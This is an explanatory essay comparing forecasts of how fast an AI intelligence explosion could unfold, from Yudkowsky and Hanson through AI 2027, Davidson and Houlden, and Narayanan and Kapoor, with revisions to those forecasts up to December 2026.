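*AI 2027*, the scenario with 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, is faster than most of these forecasts. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. The median forecast for the time from that point to an AI far better than any human at AI research was eight months. Superintelligence in every intellectual field was expected five months later. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate these 13 months with ten years of progress at the recent pace, and give about a 20% chance of something faster.

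In October 2027, the scenario's AIs think 57 times as fast as people. At that speed, 13 months amount to about 62 subjective years, so even in this forecast no single AI has a century to think. In the models behind the forecast, the main limits on progress are computing power for experiments and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running.

The authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, have since changed their dates several times:

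- **December 2025.** AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.
- **April 2026.** In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
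- **August 2026.** The authors judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model.
- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They saw a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

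Small changes in the inputs can shift these dates substantially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would amount to full automation of coding. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts full automation in May 2028. If the gain instead doubles every 3.6 months, as Lifland and colleagues calculate from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date moves to November 2027.

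The November revision followed METR's report that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. By that measure, progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. They take this as a reason to expect faster progress, but it also casts doubt on how well their model predicts takeoff.

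### A century in a decade, or decades of adoption

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that AI could bring a century's worth of progress in technology as a whole, not only AI, in less than a decade. They argue from growth rates instead of the speed of any one mind. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined effort rises steeply, even without a feedback loop in AI research.

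A century of progress in a decade is an average speedup of ten, which is tiny compared with the growth in thinking they describe. The gap allows for duplicated work and for physical limits such as slow experiments and a shortage of factories and equipment. They expect progress to be uneven, with the largest gains in fields that rely mostly on thinking and simulation. By Amdahl's law, though, even a tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten now take up less than a tenth of the time.

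Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider it possible that AI progress alone could compress "years into months or less". They conclude that four kinds of friction might not prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. But they don't say that an explosion is likely. They cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, once those have been checked.

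In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. Electric power took about 40 years to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reason to be cautious, since mistakes there can do serious harm. On this view, the speed of a machine's thoughts matters little, because people and institutions would still need years to learn where they can rely on the machine.

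This argument is strong for the wider economy but weaker for AI research, because AI companies can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it, and they don't need an outside customer or regulator to approve how they write code. A fast takeoff inside a few companies could therefore coincide with slow adoption elsewhere, at least for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that conclusion too, because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise far above the human level, and they expect systems to learn much of what they need through real-world use.

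### The positions compared

The durations in the table cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Length of takeoff | Speed of thought assumed | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008 debate) | Weeks or less | Up to a million times human speed | The AI's ability to improve its own design |
| Hanson (2008 debate) | World output doubles every few months | About 1,000 times for a typical emulation, in his later book | Exchange of innovations across the economy |
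| Bostrom (2014) | Minutes to days possible | 10,000 to a million times in his examples | Recalcitrance, possibly very low |
| Christiano (2018) | Years | No set figure | Each system is only somewhat better than the last |
| Davidson (2023) | Median of three years | No set figure | Growth of effective compute |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Ten times or more | Computing power for experiments |
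| *AI 2027* (2025) | About 13 months | 57 times by October 2027 | Experiments and research taste |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Three years of progress in one, with 60% probability | 30 times at the start | Diminishing returns, computing power and the limits of software |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | A century of technology in a decade | No set figure | Physical experiments and industry |
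| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Years of AI progress in months or less, if an explosion happens | No set figure | Four frictions, none of them clearly decisive |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Decades | Makes little difference | Adoption by people and institutions |

Forecasts have assumed smaller speedups as real AI systems have advanced. Those made before language models assume speedups of thousands to millions. Since 2024, forecasts have used speedups in the tens, with most of the extra thinking coming from running many copies of the AI. These later forecasts still predict a takeoff of months or years, so a takeoff that is fast in the everyday sense doesn't depend on the extreme speeds.

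### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's slow takeoff hasn't happened yet. He now thinks a much faster one is possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If it came in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so takeoff would be fast by his test.

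Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. If the period Davidson was forecasting for AI research began then, his 2023 odds give a 10% chance of full automation by August 2027, 30% by August 2029 and 70% by August 2036. This comparison is rough, because work that Claude leads under supervision isn't quite the same as work it could do alone, so the period may have begun at another time. Even so, the latest *AI 2027* forecast falls at the fast end of Davidson's range, which he considered unlikely.

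Davidson and Houlden start from full automation of AI research, which has not arrived. But Cotra calculates that if software supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, it is already improving about three times as fast as before. That is more than Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of the speedup from full automation, so the low end of their range now looks too cautious. Aschenbrenner's compressed decade hasn't begun either. He thought AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027, which could still happen.

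MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give a fixed starting date for their decade. This year's results in mathematics fit their expectation that fields without experiments would move first, but are little evidence about fields that need experiments. Two years is also too short to test a forecast of decades. Adoption has been quick by one measure. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, though they expect that growth to slow soon. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much they have reorganised their work around it.

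METR's report has moved many forecasts in the same direction. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had expected to wait most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. These revisions rely heavily on one report about one company, so they aren't independent evidence. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

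Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

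The clearest objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and getting from there to AI that surpasses experts in every field may require data that developers have to collect outside AI research. People who expect a long takeoff usually doubt this step, and METR's findings provide no evidence about it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less than the headline figure suggests, and the pace depends partly on how quickly the company can add chips.

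### Does anyone still expect minutes?

None of the recent forecasts with explicit odds has a category for minutes. The shortest period in Davidson's 2023 forecast is three months, and the shortest in his work with Houlden is four months. After the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

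Yudkowsky comes closest to defending a takeoff of minutes, without committing to it. Davidson and Houlden quote his 2013 forecast of an explosion that takes "months or years, or days or seconds". The range reflects his view that nobody knows a law that would rule out the shortest times. In 2025, he and Soares estimated that existing hardware could support thought at 10,000 times human speed. Both claims are about what is physically possible, and neither is evidence that a takeoff of minutes is likely.

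A better argument for a takeoff of minutes starts from how efficiently people learn. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after AI research is fully automated, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. A developer who used that whole gain to shorten a three-month training run would finish it in 13 minutes. The length of training runs is one of the main obstacles to such a fast takeoff, and a single discovery could in principle remove it.

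But the developer would probably first need many ordinary experiments to make the discovery and confirm that it worked. The 13-minute run would also produce an AI only as capable as the previous one. To go far beyond human level, the developer would have to use part of the gain to train a better model, which takes longer, or repeat the process many times.

Someone defending a forecast of minutes can also measure takeoff from a very late starting point. If an accelerating formula has no minimum generation time, most of the growth always happens in the last few minutes. In the calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures, those minutes come at the end of a 19-month acceleration, most of which people could watch as it happened.
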